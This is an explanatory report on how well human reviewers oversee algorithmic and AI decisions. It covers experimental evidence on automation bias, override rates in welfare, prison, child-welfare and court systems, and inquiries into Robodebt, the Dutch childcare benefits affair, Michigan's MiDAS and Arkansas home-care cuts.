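| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
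| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. They haven't tested this explanation directly, but it fits the results in both rows.

Pell's caseworker could be in either row. If she has only the payroll entries the model already used, she is probably like the people judging hotel reviews, and the agency may make fewer mistakes by leaving her out of the decision. If she phones the old employer first, she is more like the people identifying birds.

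Total accuracy is also the wrong measure for a safeguard. If 95 of 100 flags are right, and a caseworker rejects three of the five wrong flags along with six of the right ones, accuracy drops from 95 to 92 per cent. In a comparison like Vaccaro's, she has made the system worse. Yet her error detection rate, the share of wrong outputs she catches, is 60 per cent. Her decisions let three tenants keep rent money they are owed, but also let six people keep money they aren't owed until somebody looks again. Many people would accept that trade, though perhaps not if the six were running a large fraud.

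The hotel review figures also don't separate the AI mistakes people corrected from the mistakes they added. People and the AI together made four more mistakes per hundred than the AI alone, but people may have corrected ten of its mistakes and added fourteen, or corrected none and added four. An agency considering whether to keep its reviewers needs both numbers.

### Newer evidence from generative AI

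Most of these experiments used tools that produce a score or a label. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their review for generative AI, which produces text or other content. They used AI agents to find and read the studies, and by October 2026 had 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with generative AI did better than people alone by 0.53. In the 171 results where researchers had also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse by 0.35 than the better of people alone and AI alone.

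That gap is larger than in the earlier review, but the margins of error overlap, so it may not have grown. The new review covers only peer-reviewed papers, and the models in them are generally older than those agencies can buy today. If newer models outperform their human checkers at more tasks, the split in the earlier review suggests that checking will more often reduce accuracy. The results also combine measures of speed, creativity and correctness, and neither review gives separate results for officials who decide cases about the public. The authors checked only small samples of the AI agents' work themselves.

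Text also gives reviewers misleading reasons to trust it. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which people took a fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign that an answer was accurate. Experienced programmers took an AI agent's plan as a faithful account of what it would do. If Pell's agency replaced the number 87 with a well-written paragraph about her "undeclared second employer", the caseworker might find the paragraph harder to doubt than the number.

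### Remedies that researchers have tried

Lawmakers seem to like explanations best as a remedy, but explanations have a mixed record. They did not improve estimates in Green and Chen's 2019 experiment, and Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect across the older studies. In the generative AI studies, people gained more from the AI when it gave explanations. But that comparison is between different experiments, which may have differed in other ways, and it shows only that people did better than they would have alone, not that they got better at rejecting bad advice. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, written by researchers, describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations even after an explanation and several rounds of practice.

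Asking people to decide before they see the advice has worked better. In the bail cases in Green and Chen's 2019 experiment, showing participants the score closed 46 per cent of the gap between unaided people and the algorithm, while asking for their own estimate first closed 60 per cent. Asking first also cut the racial difference in how much the score raised participants' estimates by about four fifths. Part of the benefit came from practice, since participants' first estimates were better than those of people who never saw a score. But accuracy improved only slightly, and participants still could not tell which scores to distrust.

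This is one way to force people to reflect. In *To Trust or to Think*, Zana Buçinca and colleagues call such methods "cognitive forcing functions" and report that they can reduce overreliance on AI.

Participants whom Green and Chen told the true outcome after each case made worse estimates than those who saw only the score. After the first case, many began to answer 0 or 100 per cent, as if a yes-or-no outcome called for a certain prediction. Yet the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study asked for more feedback, and EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance. This recommendation may be compatible with Green and Chen's result. A caseworker who read in a monthly report that she had confirmed nine of ten wrong flags would learn something that she couldn't learn from one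 surprising case, but Green and Chen didn't test that kind of feedback.

Training can also include a warning, and the same study came close to testing one. Participants who had learned that their tool might lead them to discriminate followed it as often as others followed a tool they believed to be fair. A written warning about automation bias in a manual seems unlikely to have more effect.

There is less evidence on workload. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) cites earlier research in which time pressure and complex tasks may have increased overreliance, while having to answer to others reduced automation bias. These findings support giving caseworkers more time and asking them for their reasons. But none of the experiments described here varied the number of cases per day, so they don't show whether Pell's agency should cut the caseload from sixty files to forty or to ten.

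An agency can also give the person and the software different parts of a case instead of having both judge all of it. The software could match payroll records while the caseworker calls employers. Only three of the 106 experiments in the 2024 review used a planned division like this, and their average gain was too uncertain to support a firm conclusion. In the generative AI studies, dividing the work was associated with better results, though Vaccaro and colleagues caution that this doesn't establish cause. Dividing the work is perhaps the most promising idea on the list because it gives the person something to do that the software can't.

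### Routine, caseload and blame

Judging from their pay, Green and Chen's participants went through forty profiles in about fifteen minutes. The European professionals made twelve choices. Pell's caseworker handles sixty files a day, or more than 13,000 a year, and nearly all the flags she sees are right. She probably finds it much harder to check the next flag carefully than someone who started ten minutes ago would.

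A short experiment may also make oversight look better than it is, because it can't capture the gradual loss of skill that Mitchell and colleagues warn about and that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. But it may make oversight look worse too, since real staff have years to learn a system's typical mistakes. That experience may have helped the child welfare workers in Allegheny County who overrode many of their tool's errors.

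The stakes also differ. A participant in the 2019 experiment could lose at most five cents on a bad estimate. Pell's caseworker may have to answer to her manager for rejecting a flag, which gives her a reason to press "confirm" even when she has doubts.

The judge in the Wisconsin trial faced real defendants, an ordinary court schedule and possible public anger if a release went wrong. But the trial tested only whether showing the judge a score helped, not whether the judge could be made better at rejecting bad scores.

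## Records of officials working with algorithms

Agencies usually log what a system recommended and what the official then decided. Unlike experiments, these logs can cover years of ordinary work with real claimants and managers. The easiest measure to calculate from them is the override rate, the share of all outputs that reviewers change. It was very low in two well-known European systems.

### Polish job centres and Catalan prisons

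From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a computer program to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. The program scored their answers to 24 questions about matters such as education and willingness to work. People in the third profile, whom it rated furthest from finding work, could get very little help. Clerks could change a person's profile, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, reported in 2015 that they had done so in only 0.58 per cent of cases. The foundation attributed this to lack of time, fear of having to answer to supervisors, and a belief that the computer was more objective.

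The figure may understate the clerks' influence. A clerk who thought somebody needed training could perhaps steer the interview towards answers that produced the right profile, and the log would then show no override.

Catalan prisons have used RisCanvi since 2009 to estimate the risk that a prisoner will harm himself, be violent in prison, break the terms of his leave, or reoffend after release. Staff use these estimates when deciding on leave and parole. According to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, about 750 people work with the tool daily, and about 100 of them are "validators" who decide whether the risk level should stand.

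Three published figures for how often staff change the algorithm's result differ. Jordi Camps, the official in charge of rehabilitation, told AlgorithmWatch that the validators' decision matches the algorithm's in at least 95 per cent of cases. *RisCanvi* (Pascual, 2021) reports that Camps also told the newspaper El País that staff change the result in only 1 per cent. The magazine Telos cites another newspaper, La Vanguardia, which reported that staff had contradicted the algorithm in 3.2 per cent of 89,638 uses since 2009, or about 2,900. Only this last figure comes with a total number of uses, and it seems to cover only some of the assessments, because an official audit counted almost 175,000 between 2010 and 2021, even without those recorded when prisoners left.

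Even at 5 per cent, staff rarely disagree with the score, but they also supply most of the information behind it, as Martínez Garay (2025) explains in *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España*, an assessment by researchers in Valencia. Psychologists, teachers and social workers who see the prisoner regularly record evidence on up to 43 risk factors, such as nine positive drug tests out of twelve or a teacher's remark that the prisoner has been missing classes. Some factors, such as hostility and impulsivity, are themselves professional judgments. If a psychologist thinks a prisoner is dangerous, the score therefore already includes that view, whereas Joan Pell's caseworker received a number based on data she had no part in recording.

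*El Estado algorítmico*, a study of RisCanvi and VioGén, a Spanish police tool, argues less charitably that automation bias and a wish to protect themselves lead officials to set aside their own judgment. That would also explain the low rate, but the study draws on legal sources, technical assessments and institutional documents, so it can't show how much of the agreement is deference.

Martínez Garay reports that prosecutors, who have no part in producing the score, also attach great importance to a medium or high rating when courts review a prisoner's case. According to AlgorithmWatch, a prisoner would find it very hard to appeal against the score itself, because judges treat the decision as the prison administration's.

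### Whether the unchanged scores were right

An override rate doesn't show whether the outputs that staff did not override were correct. To check that, somebody has to find out what happened to the people concerned.

The Catalan audit, Dribia Data Research's *Informe Tiresias* (2024), covered 220,672 assessments of 44,605 prisoners. Its figures on reoffending after release come from a much smaller group, who left prison in 2015 and whom researchers followed until 2020. About 7 per cent of this group returned to prison for a violent offence. The full 43-factor version of the algorithm had rated only 28 per cent of those people high-risk, and 10 per cent of the rest of the group.

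Applied to 1,000 released prisoners, these rates give roughly the following picture:

| | Rated high | Rated low or medium |
|---|---|---|
| Returned for a violent offence | 19 | 49 |
| Did not | 93 | 839 |

About five in six high ratings were false alarms, and 49 of the 68 violent reoffenders had a lower rating, so 142 results turned out wrong. If staff changed between 10 and 50 results per 1,000, they can't have corrected most of these errors, even if every change was an improvement.

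This doesn't show that the staff were careless. A prisoner with a 5 per cent chance of reoffending violently should get a low rating, and one in twenty such prisoners will still reoffend violently. The auditors also point out that the cut-offs were chosen to keep false alarms down, which means missing more people, and that no cut-off would do well on every measure. Neither the audit nor the override rate shows how many of the 142 a careful psychologist could have spotted. The audit examined only the algorithm's results, so it can't show whether staff were right when they did intervene.

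The decision can also change the outcome. A prisoner whom the tool rates high-risk may get treatment or an electronic tag that stops him from reoffending, which makes him look like a false alarm in the data.

VioGén, which estimates the risk that a violent partner will attack a woman again, raises the same difficulty with higher stakes. Eticas' outside audit, *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, reports that police officers keep the automatic score 95 per cent of the time. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024) describes one such case. An officer in Madrid clicked through 35 yes-or-no questions about Lobna Hemid, and the program returned "low risk". The police kept that score and sent her home without further protection. Her husband killed her seven weeks later.

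In the log, Hemid's case is one of many unchanged scores, most of them for women who were not attacked again. Martínez Garay finds VioGén good at identifying low risk in this sense, but cautions that killings are so rare that any tool will miss some.

Override rates also leave out cases with no score to override. In Catalonia, 7,302 prisoners were involved in violent incidents between 2017 and 2022, and 5,785 of them had no valid risk assessment at the time, according to Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025). Either staff had not done one, or it had passed its six-month limit, so validators had no current score to override.

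### A technical fault in Allegheny County

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, created something close to a test with known answers. Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which calls about possible neglect or abuse to send for investigation. Since August 2016 they have seen a score from 1 to 20 that estimates the risk to the children. If the estimated risk that a child will end up in care is high enough, the screen labels the call a "mandatory" investigation, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

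For some time, faulty database queries fed zeros into the model for families that had a history, so workers saw the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with what the workers had done. Their data cover 11,802 calls from January 2015 to December 2017 in which the worker had a real choice.

| Calls | Share sent for investigation |
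|---|---|
| Labelled mandatory | 66% |
| Labelled mandatory by mistake | 57% |
| Shown a score of 11–15 that was too low | Almost 60% |
| Shown a score of 11–15 that was correct or too high | About 30% |

The workers clearly noticed some of the errors. When a middling score should have been higher, they were about twice as likely to order an investigation. They were much less likely to notice a score that was too high, unless it was among the highest. Even among the highest scores, they still ordered investigations in 57 per cent of the cases wrongly marked as mandatory.

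"Mistaken" here means that the score differed from what the model would have produced with the right data, so a mistaken score was not necessarily wrong about the child. Visits to families give some independent support for the workers' choices. Among the calls scored 11 to 15 that the workers sent on, social workers who visited the family opened a case for more than half of those with an underestimated score, compared with 15 per cent of the others. Nobody visited the families whose calls the hotline rejected, so it is impossible to tell from the data how many children the workers missed.

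The workers also took the tool into account. They sent about 45 per cent of calls for investigation both before and after it was introduced, but the share rose from 58 to 71 per cent among calls that the corrected model would label mandatory. The overall rate fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for white children, so the racial gap didn't widen.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the workers did well because they heard the call and could still open the county's own records, which contained the family history missing from the model's data. The workers had also learned the job before the tool existed, which is worrying for agencies that hire people who have never worked without a score. The study can't show how such staff would have done. The tool displayed no explanation, which may also have helped. Workers shown a list of factors might have noticed the zeros, or they might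 have decided that they didn't need to open the records.

### American judges and the score

Judges in Kentucky departed from their tool's recommendations far more often. A 2011 state law made release without a cash payment the default for defendants with low or moderate scores and required judges to give a reason for deciding otherwise. Megan Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, examined more than a million Kentucky criminal cases. If judges had followed the recommendations, about 90 per cent of defendants would have been released without paying. At the first bail decision, judges released 29 per cent on those terms, so they rejected the default about two-thirds of the time it applied. The law changed their decisions at first, but the effect faded as they returned to their old habits.

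Alex Albright (2019), in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, studied the same reform and found that it widened the gap between Black and white defendants. De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise two reasons: judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more, and judges overrode low and moderate scores more often when the defendant was Black. A default of release can therefore increase inequality even if it is the same for everyone with the same score, because it helps only defendants whose judges accept it.

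Stevenson, by contrast, found no effect on racial gaps in detention after allowing for trends that differed by region. Two differences between the studies help reconcile the findings. Stevenson's adjustment removes much of the difference between counties, which Albright counts as part of the effect. Albright also looked at the judge's first decision, whereas Stevenson looked at detention, which also depends on who can raise the bail money.

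In Virginia, a tool recommends alternatives to prison for lower-risk people convicted of nonviolent felonies. Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges gave longer sentences to defendants with high scores and shorter ones to those with low scores. But there was no clear fall in reoffending, partly because judges stayed lenient with young defendants, whom the tool scores as high-risk. Courts have long treated youth as a ground for mercy, so a judge may have believed the score and still given the shorter sentence. Not every such sentence is therefore a failure to use the tool properly. Stevenson and Doleac also found some sign that racial gaps grew in the courts that relied on the scores most.

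Judges in Maryland sometimes received recommended sentences that people had miscalculated. According to a study that De-Arteaga and colleagues cite, the judges tended to follow mistakenly light recommendations for violent offences but to discount mistakenly heavy ones. So although judges in Kentucky departed in the harsher direction, judges don't always do so.

Unlike the Wisconsin bail trial, none of these studies assigned scores at random, so other changes in the courts may explain part of their results.

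### Why some officials depart and others don't

| Setting | Period | How often officials departed |
|---|---|---|
| Polish job centres | Early years of a 2014–2019 scheme | 0.58% of profiles |
| Catalan prisons | From 2009 to about 2021 | 1–5% of results |
| Allegheny hotline | August 2016 to December 2017 | 34% of "mandatory" labels |
| Kentucky bail | After the 2011 law | About two-thirds of recommendations to release without cash |

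These rates measure different things, and the offices differ in too many ways for anyone to isolate a single cause, but some explanations fit better than others.

Access to other information matters, but it isn't enough. The Allegheny workers used the call and the county's records to catch mistakes. Catalan prison staff know far more about each prisoner than a hotline worker learns from one call, yet they hardly ever changed a result, perhaps because the score already included what they knew.

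The effect of time is harder to judge, because none of these studies reports minutes per case. The Polish clerks were in a hurry and kept the computer's answer. Kentucky judges often set bail in a short phone call, yet they frequently rejected the recommendation. People in a hurry probably do whatever is easiest, which for the clerks was accepting the profile and for the judges was following their own bail habits.

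Requiring officials to justify departing from an algorithm's output discourages them from doing so, though less than one might expect. Allegheny workers took a third of the mandatory labels to a supervisor. In Kentucky, a few words could satisfy the requirement to give reasons. Such rules usually apply only to officials who disagree with the output, so accepting it takes less paperwork. Pell's agency could even this out by requiring its caseworkers to write a sentence whether they confirm or reject a flag.

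Fear of blame may also affect whether officials override a system. The EDPS notes that they may hesitate to do so because they fear the consequences if the system later proves right. But this fear can also encourage overrides, depending on which mistake becomes public. Newspapers may report that a judge freed someone who then committed a murder, but they rarely cover a defendant who spent a needless month in jail. That would help to explain why Kentucky judges overrode so many recommendations to release. It also fits the hotline workers' tendency to correct scores that were too low more readily than scores that were too high, since a missed case of abuse is the error people will ask about. In a benefits office, fear of blame may instead discourage overrides, because clearing a fraudster is a visible mistake, whereas Pell's lost rent may appear in the agency's accounts as a saving.

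### The British test on Universal Credit

The Department for Work and Pensions is now testing a model on live claims for Universal Credit, the UK's main working-age benefit. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported on 19 November that the model helps to identify claims for a "Targeted Case Review", and that the department says staff will make all the decisions. The Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* explains that such a review checks whether a person is getting the right amount, and may find an overpayment, an underpayment or possible fraud.

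A month earlier, the MP Ben Spencer had asked how many claims AI or machine-learning models had referred for investigation in each year since 2023. He also asked what share investigators had upheld, and how both figures varied by protected characteristic, such as sex, race or disability. The answer, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gave no figures and said the department does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation".

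The word "directly" means the answer would be accurate even if a model influenced who came under suspicion. A model could pick a claim for review, and the member of staff who reviews it could then suspect fraud and make the referral. The department also has a reason to want reviews that find overpayments. The same answer lists the extension of Targeted Case Reviews among the measures behind a commitment to save £14.6 billion by 2030–31.

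Human review protects claimants less at this stage than the department's assurance suggests. Staff may clear a claimant after looking at her documents, but by then she has already been through the review. They are also unlikely to notice an underpaid claimant whom the model never selected. To judge the test, outsiders would need to know what share of the model's suggestions staff decline to review, what share of reviews find nothing wrong, and how these shares differ between groups.

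The department has done part of this work before, in a fairness analysis of an earlier model that looked for fraud in requests for advance payments of Universal Credit. The analysis found a "statistically significant outcome disparity", according to documents released under freedom of information law in December 2024. The model wrongly picked out people in some groups more often than in others, including by age and nationality, but the department withheld which ages and nationalities. The department had defended that model too by pointing out that a person makes the final decision.

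## Inquiries into government systems that harmed people

A royal commission can demand the kind of figures that the Department for Work and Pensions could decline to give an MP. Australia's commission on Robodebt obtained more than 958,000 government documents and heard 115 witnesses, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Inquiries, auditors and courts with powers like these can reconstruct how wrong decisions got past everyone who might have stopped them.

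### How averaging produced false debts

Australians on benefits report their earnings every fortnight, and the law generally bases each payment on what they earned in that fortnight. The tax office knows only what each employer paid them over a longer period, often a whole year. Robodebt's software compared the two records. When the tax figure was higher, the benefits department asked the person to explain the difference. If the person didn't reply or had no payslips, the software spread the tax figure evenly over the fortnights and treated the result as their actual fortnightly earnings.

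A simplified example shows the error. Suppose the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight, and each dollar earned above A$100 in a fortnight reduces it by 50 cents. A student works for half the year, earning A$2,000 a fortnight. For the other half she studies, earns nothing and claims the benefit. She reports all of this correctly.

| | What happened | What averaging assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings over the year | A$26,000 in 13 fortnights | A$26,000 spread over 26 fortnights |
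| Earnings in each fortnight on benefit | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due each fortnight | A$500 | A$50 |
| Overpayment over 13 fortnights | A$0 | A$5,850 |

Averaging would have given the right answer if she had earned the same amount every fortnight. Many people on benefits don't, as the economist Peter Whiteford explains in *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* (The Conversation). Students are especially exposed to this error because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

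Officials had sometimes used averages before, but they had generally investigated discrepancies themselves. Robodebt automated the comparison and the calculation, and left the investigation to the person accused. The scheme went back to the financial year 2010–11, so some people needed payslips more than five years old. Later versions gave staff a larger role but still relied on averages.

Government lawyers advised in 2014, before the scheme launched, that averaging did not fit the law. The royal commission found that ministers took the proposal to cabinet without that warning. *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* concludes that the method, as the scheme used it, was neither accurate nor lawful.

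### Why winning an appeal helped only the winner

Someone who disputed a Robodebt could ask the department for a review and then go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that could re-examine the facts and cancel the debt. Joan Pell would need a similar appeal. People did win at the tribunal. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* refers to numerous rulings against income averaging at the tribunal's first level while the scheme continued.

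A first-level ruling settled one person's case and didn't oblige the department to treat anyone else differently. The tribunal heard these cases in private and didn't publish its decisions, so lawyers for later claimants couldn't cite them. The tribunal did publish its second-level decisions, but the department didn't appeal its losses to that level. The law professor Terry Carney, then a member of the tribunal, ruled several times in 2017 that averages alone could not prove a debt. The department neither appealed those rulings nor changed its method.

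This suited the department because, if one debtor in a hundred appealed and won, it could cancel that debt and keep collecting the other 99. An appeal to the second level would have put all 100 debts at risk.

Secrecy explains only part of the delay. Whiteford publicly questioned the method in 2017, according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated that year and recommended clearer letters and more help for claimants, but did not resolve whether averaging was lawful. The royal commission's report later criticised the offices of the Ombudsman and the Information Commissioner (barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) gives extracts).

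### The case that stopped Robodebt, and the bill

In 2019 Victoria Legal Aid, a public legal service, helped two women challenge their debts in the Federal Court. After Madeleine Masterton sued, the department recalculated her debt as zero, which left the court little to decide. Deanna Amato, whose tax refund the department had taken, continued her case. Because of the litigation, the government asked its Solicitor-General for an opinion, and he advised that a debt could not be based on averages alone.

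According to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), the government announced in November 2019 that it would stop raising debts solely on that basis. Days later it agreed to a court declaration that Amato's debt was invalid, so no judge had to decide the case at a contested hearing. The prospect of a public ruling that everyone could cite made the government concede after years of private rulings had failed to do so.

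By then the department had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. In 2020 the government settled a class action by agreeing to repay the A$751 million it had collected, plus A$112 million in interest, as The Conversation reports. The interest payment also had to cover legal costs (Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*).

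That settlement came before the royal commission, so it didn't take account of what the commission uncovered. The claimants appealed it in 2024 and won a second settlement, which the Federal Court approved on 23 June 2026 (Services Australia, *New robodebt class action settlement*). About 125,000 registered claimants will share A$475 million (Garbutt-Young, *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*). That is an average of about A$3,800 each. The government also set aside up to A$73.5 million for administration and legal costs (SBS, *Government to pay further $475m to robodebt victims in class action settlement*). Because both actions ended in agreement, no judge decided whether any official had knowingly broken the law.

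### When the courts upheld the harm

The Dutch tax authority paid childcare benefit in advance and checked later whether recipients were entitled to it. From 2013 it used a machine-learning model to score applications for risk, and officials examined those with high scores. Not having Dutch nationality could raise a score, but the officials didn't learn what had raised the scores of the applications they examined.

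The model helped determine who came under suspicion, but people and legal rules caused much of the harm afterwards. Anti-fraud staff treated parents as suspects because those parents used the same childminding agency. A parent who couldn't prove that she had paid her full share of the costs might have to repay the entire year's benefit. For example, a parent might have received €12,000 towards childcare that cost €13,000, and been able to prove only €900 of the €1,000 she was supposed to pay herself. Under the all-or-nothing approach, she would have owed the full €12,000, although a proportionate correction would have been small.

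Parents could appeal, and some took their cases to the Council of State, the highest administrative court. The court was independent and had full power to correct the decisions, but for years it confirmed them. It accepted the all-or-nothing approach until October 2019, when it decided that the law had allowed proportionate decisions. Parents also struggled to find out what they had done wrong. Some who asked for their files received pages that officials had almost entirely blacked out.

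In 2017, the National Ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of several hundred parents and recommended compensation, but the authority largely carried on as before. Reporters at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws kept investigating, and a few members of parliament obtained documents through their questions. A parliamentary inquiry published its report, "Unprecedented injustice", in December 2020, and the government resigned a month later. The ministry responsible still uses that phrase in its progress report on repairing the harm, *Aanbieding Voortgangsrapportage heersteloperatie toeslagen* (Dutch Ministry of Finance, 2026).

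The repair will cost far more than the fraud controls could plausibly have saved. In March the Dutch government (2026) expected the whole operation to need no more than the €11.6 billion it had made available. About 69,500 parents had applied by the end of 2023, according to the government, so the budget comes to about €167,000 per applicant. Less than half of this goes to parents as compensation for the original decisions. The government reports that parents the authority recognises as victims have received about €40,400 on average after the first two assessments, while a family that used every scheme received about €117,500, not counting awards for additional damage. The budget also pays for debt relief, help for children and former partners, and the staff who assess each case.

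Even so, the Dutch government aims to finish the financial compensation only at the end of 2027. Another 286 parents applied for additional damages in April and May 2026, after the deadline (Dutch government). The data protection regulator fined the authority €2.75 million for its use of nationality in this affair, which is less than 0.025% of the repair budget.

### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

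Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency let software decide that people had committed fraud. The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, looked for mismatches between what claimants and employers had reported and sent the claimant a questionnaire. Plaintiffs in a federal lawsuit said the system could treat a failure to respond as an admission, and that it sometimes spread a quarter's wages evenly across the weeks, the same mistake as in Robodebt but over a shorter period. The agency then demanded repayment of the benefits plus a penalty of up to four times that amount, and took the money from wages and tax refunds.

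Grant Bauserman's case shows how little an objection could achieve. In December 2014, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency told him that he owed $19,910. He protested on its website, and the state's hearing office received his protest but returned it to the agency. In June 2015 the agency seized his tax refund, as the Michigan Supreme Court recounts in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022). Three months later, staff finally read what he had sent, found that he had been entitled to every payment, and declared the fraud finding void.

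People who did get a hearing usually won. The state auditor found in 2016 that appeals had confirmed only 8 per cent of the fraud findings, and that the agency had not given people proper notice of the accusations (Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017)). But more than 26,000 appeals of all kinds were waiting in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016).

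The agency also reviewed 62,784 cases in which people had never appealed and reversed about 70 per cent of them, according to MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017). MiDAS had resolved 40,195 of these cases on its own, and the agency reversed 85 per cent of those. The Associated Press (2017) reported an earlier figure of 93 per cent, which people still often quote. It came from the first 22,427 automatic cases the agency checked.

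These totals also imply that the agency reversed roughly 9,800 of the other 22,589 fraud findings, which the software had not made alone. Involving a person somewhere in the process evidently helped, or else staff handled the clearer cases, but 43 per cent of these findings were still reversed. A reversal removed the finding of fraud, but some of these people may still have received too much through an honest mistake.

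It is hard to say which outside pressure mattered most. Claimants sued in federal court in April 2015, and that August the agency began requiring trained staff to review every potential fraud case. Local television had been reporting on the victims. Representative Sander Levin later requested the review that exposed the error rate, and the two state audits came after the agency had changed its practice. According to Government Technology, officials still would not explain in 2017 why MiDAS had gone wrong, though appeal judges' rulings and records obtained by reporters suggested problems with the data.

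State of Michigan's *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds* (2019) reports that nearly 40,000 people received refunds totalling more than $20.8 million. The refunds did not compensate people for lost homes, ruined credit or months of worry, and the state fought such compensation for seven years. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court held that people can claim damages from the state for violations of the state constitution, unless the constitution leaves enforcement to another branch of government or an adequate remedy already exists. Two dissenting justices thought only the legislature could create such a claim.

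The state then agreed to pay $20 million, and a court gave the settlement final approval in January 2024 (Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024)). The class contained only about 3,000 people (Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (2024)). Claimants had to act within six months of first losing money, so the courts excluded anyone from whom the agency had first collected before 9 March 2015. Most people who got refunds therefore received no compensation for the harm.

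### Arkansas nurses without discretion

For about seventeen years, state nurses in Arkansas decided how many hours of home care a disabled person needed. From January 2016, nurses still visited and asked 286 questions, but an algorithm used the answers to place the person in one of 23 tiers, each with a fixed number of weekly hours. The nurses could not move anyone to another tier, according to the Arkansas Supreme Court's decision in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017). Australia's aged-care assessors have worked under the same arrangement since 2025.

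Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy and needs help with all daily activities, went from 56 hours of care a week to 32. According to the lawsuit he joined, 47 per cent of people lost hours and 43 per cent gained them. Some of the gains may have corrected unfair differences between nurses' decisions, which was the state's reason for the change. But people who lost hours described going without food and lying in soiled clothes.

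Hardly anyone had known the algorithm was coming. The formal notice of the new rules mentioned a pay rise for carers, from $4.19 to $4.50 per quarter-hour, but not the new method. A letter told recipients that they would "continue to receive the same services". The method did appear in the 242-page packet of rules that accompanied the notice.

Appeals were nearly useless because a hearing officer could check only whether the person was in the tier the software had chosen. Kevin De Liban, the legal aid lawyer who led the challenge, at one stage counted nine successes in 196 appeals. In 2016 his client Ethel Jacobs, who was 90 and had advanced dementia, took the department to federal court. During the trial, the algorithm's inventor worked through her assessment and found that the state's software had put her in the wrong category (Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal Judge Orders DHS to Stop Benefit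 Cuts* (2016)). The software supplier had used a version that ignored diabetes and had also coded cerebral palsy incorrectly, and nobody at the department had noticed.

In *Jacobs v. Gillespie* (2016), the US District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas ruled for Jacobs because the department had not given her a proper explanation of the cut. The court rejected her argument that the department needed clearer standards for setting hours. The department could therefore keep the algorithm if it improved its letters.

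In May 2018 a state court barred the method for everyone because of the defective notice, but only until the department adopted it properly (Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court ordered information*). The department promptly issued an emergency rule with the same method. The judge held the department in contempt, but the state's supreme court reversed the contempt finding because the rule didn't breach the exact terms of the injunction (Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, 2019). The state replaced the system only after pressure from legislators, which followed a television series and a campaign by recipients, according to the claimants' lawyers in *Medicaid Home-Based Care*.

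The replacement, which began in 2019, also used algorithms, and under it the department cut people off before their appeals. Legal Aid of Arkansas says in *Three disabled Arkansans obtain historic settlement and program improvements* (2023) that it had warned at least 18 times between 2016 and 2019 that this kept happening. Under American law, states are usually immune from damages in such cases, so three recipients sued the officials personally. In December 2022 a federal appeals court refused to dismiss the claims. The case settled the next year for $460,000, paid by the state, and a promise to retrain staff and report regularly to Legal Aid. Each plaintiff received $120,000 (Albarado (2023), in *Disabled Arkansans obtain settlement, program improvements in lawsuit against DHS officials*). The roughly 11,000 other recipients got better procedures but no money.

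### What forced each correction

| Case | Safeguard on paper | What failed first | Who forced the change | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Appeal to an independent tribunal | Legal checks before launch | Federal Court litigation | Over 4 years to stop; nearly 11 to the second settlement |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Officials reviewed high scores; appeal to the highest court | Review by officials who couldn't see the reasons | Journalists and parliament, after an ombudsman's warning | About 6 years from the model's launch to the court's change of mind; compensation until 2027 |
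| MiDAS | Notice and a hearing | Notice | Lawsuits and press reports, with pressure from Congress | 22 months to stop; 10 years to the settlement |
| Arkansas home care | Public consultation; appeal | Notice of the new rule | Courts, then the legislature | 28 months to the statewide bar; over 7 years to the settlement |

The third column involves some judgment, since one could say that the Dutch affair began with a harsh reading of the law and the model only added victims. In every case, though, the first failure came before anyone appealed, and the appeal then dealt with people one by one.

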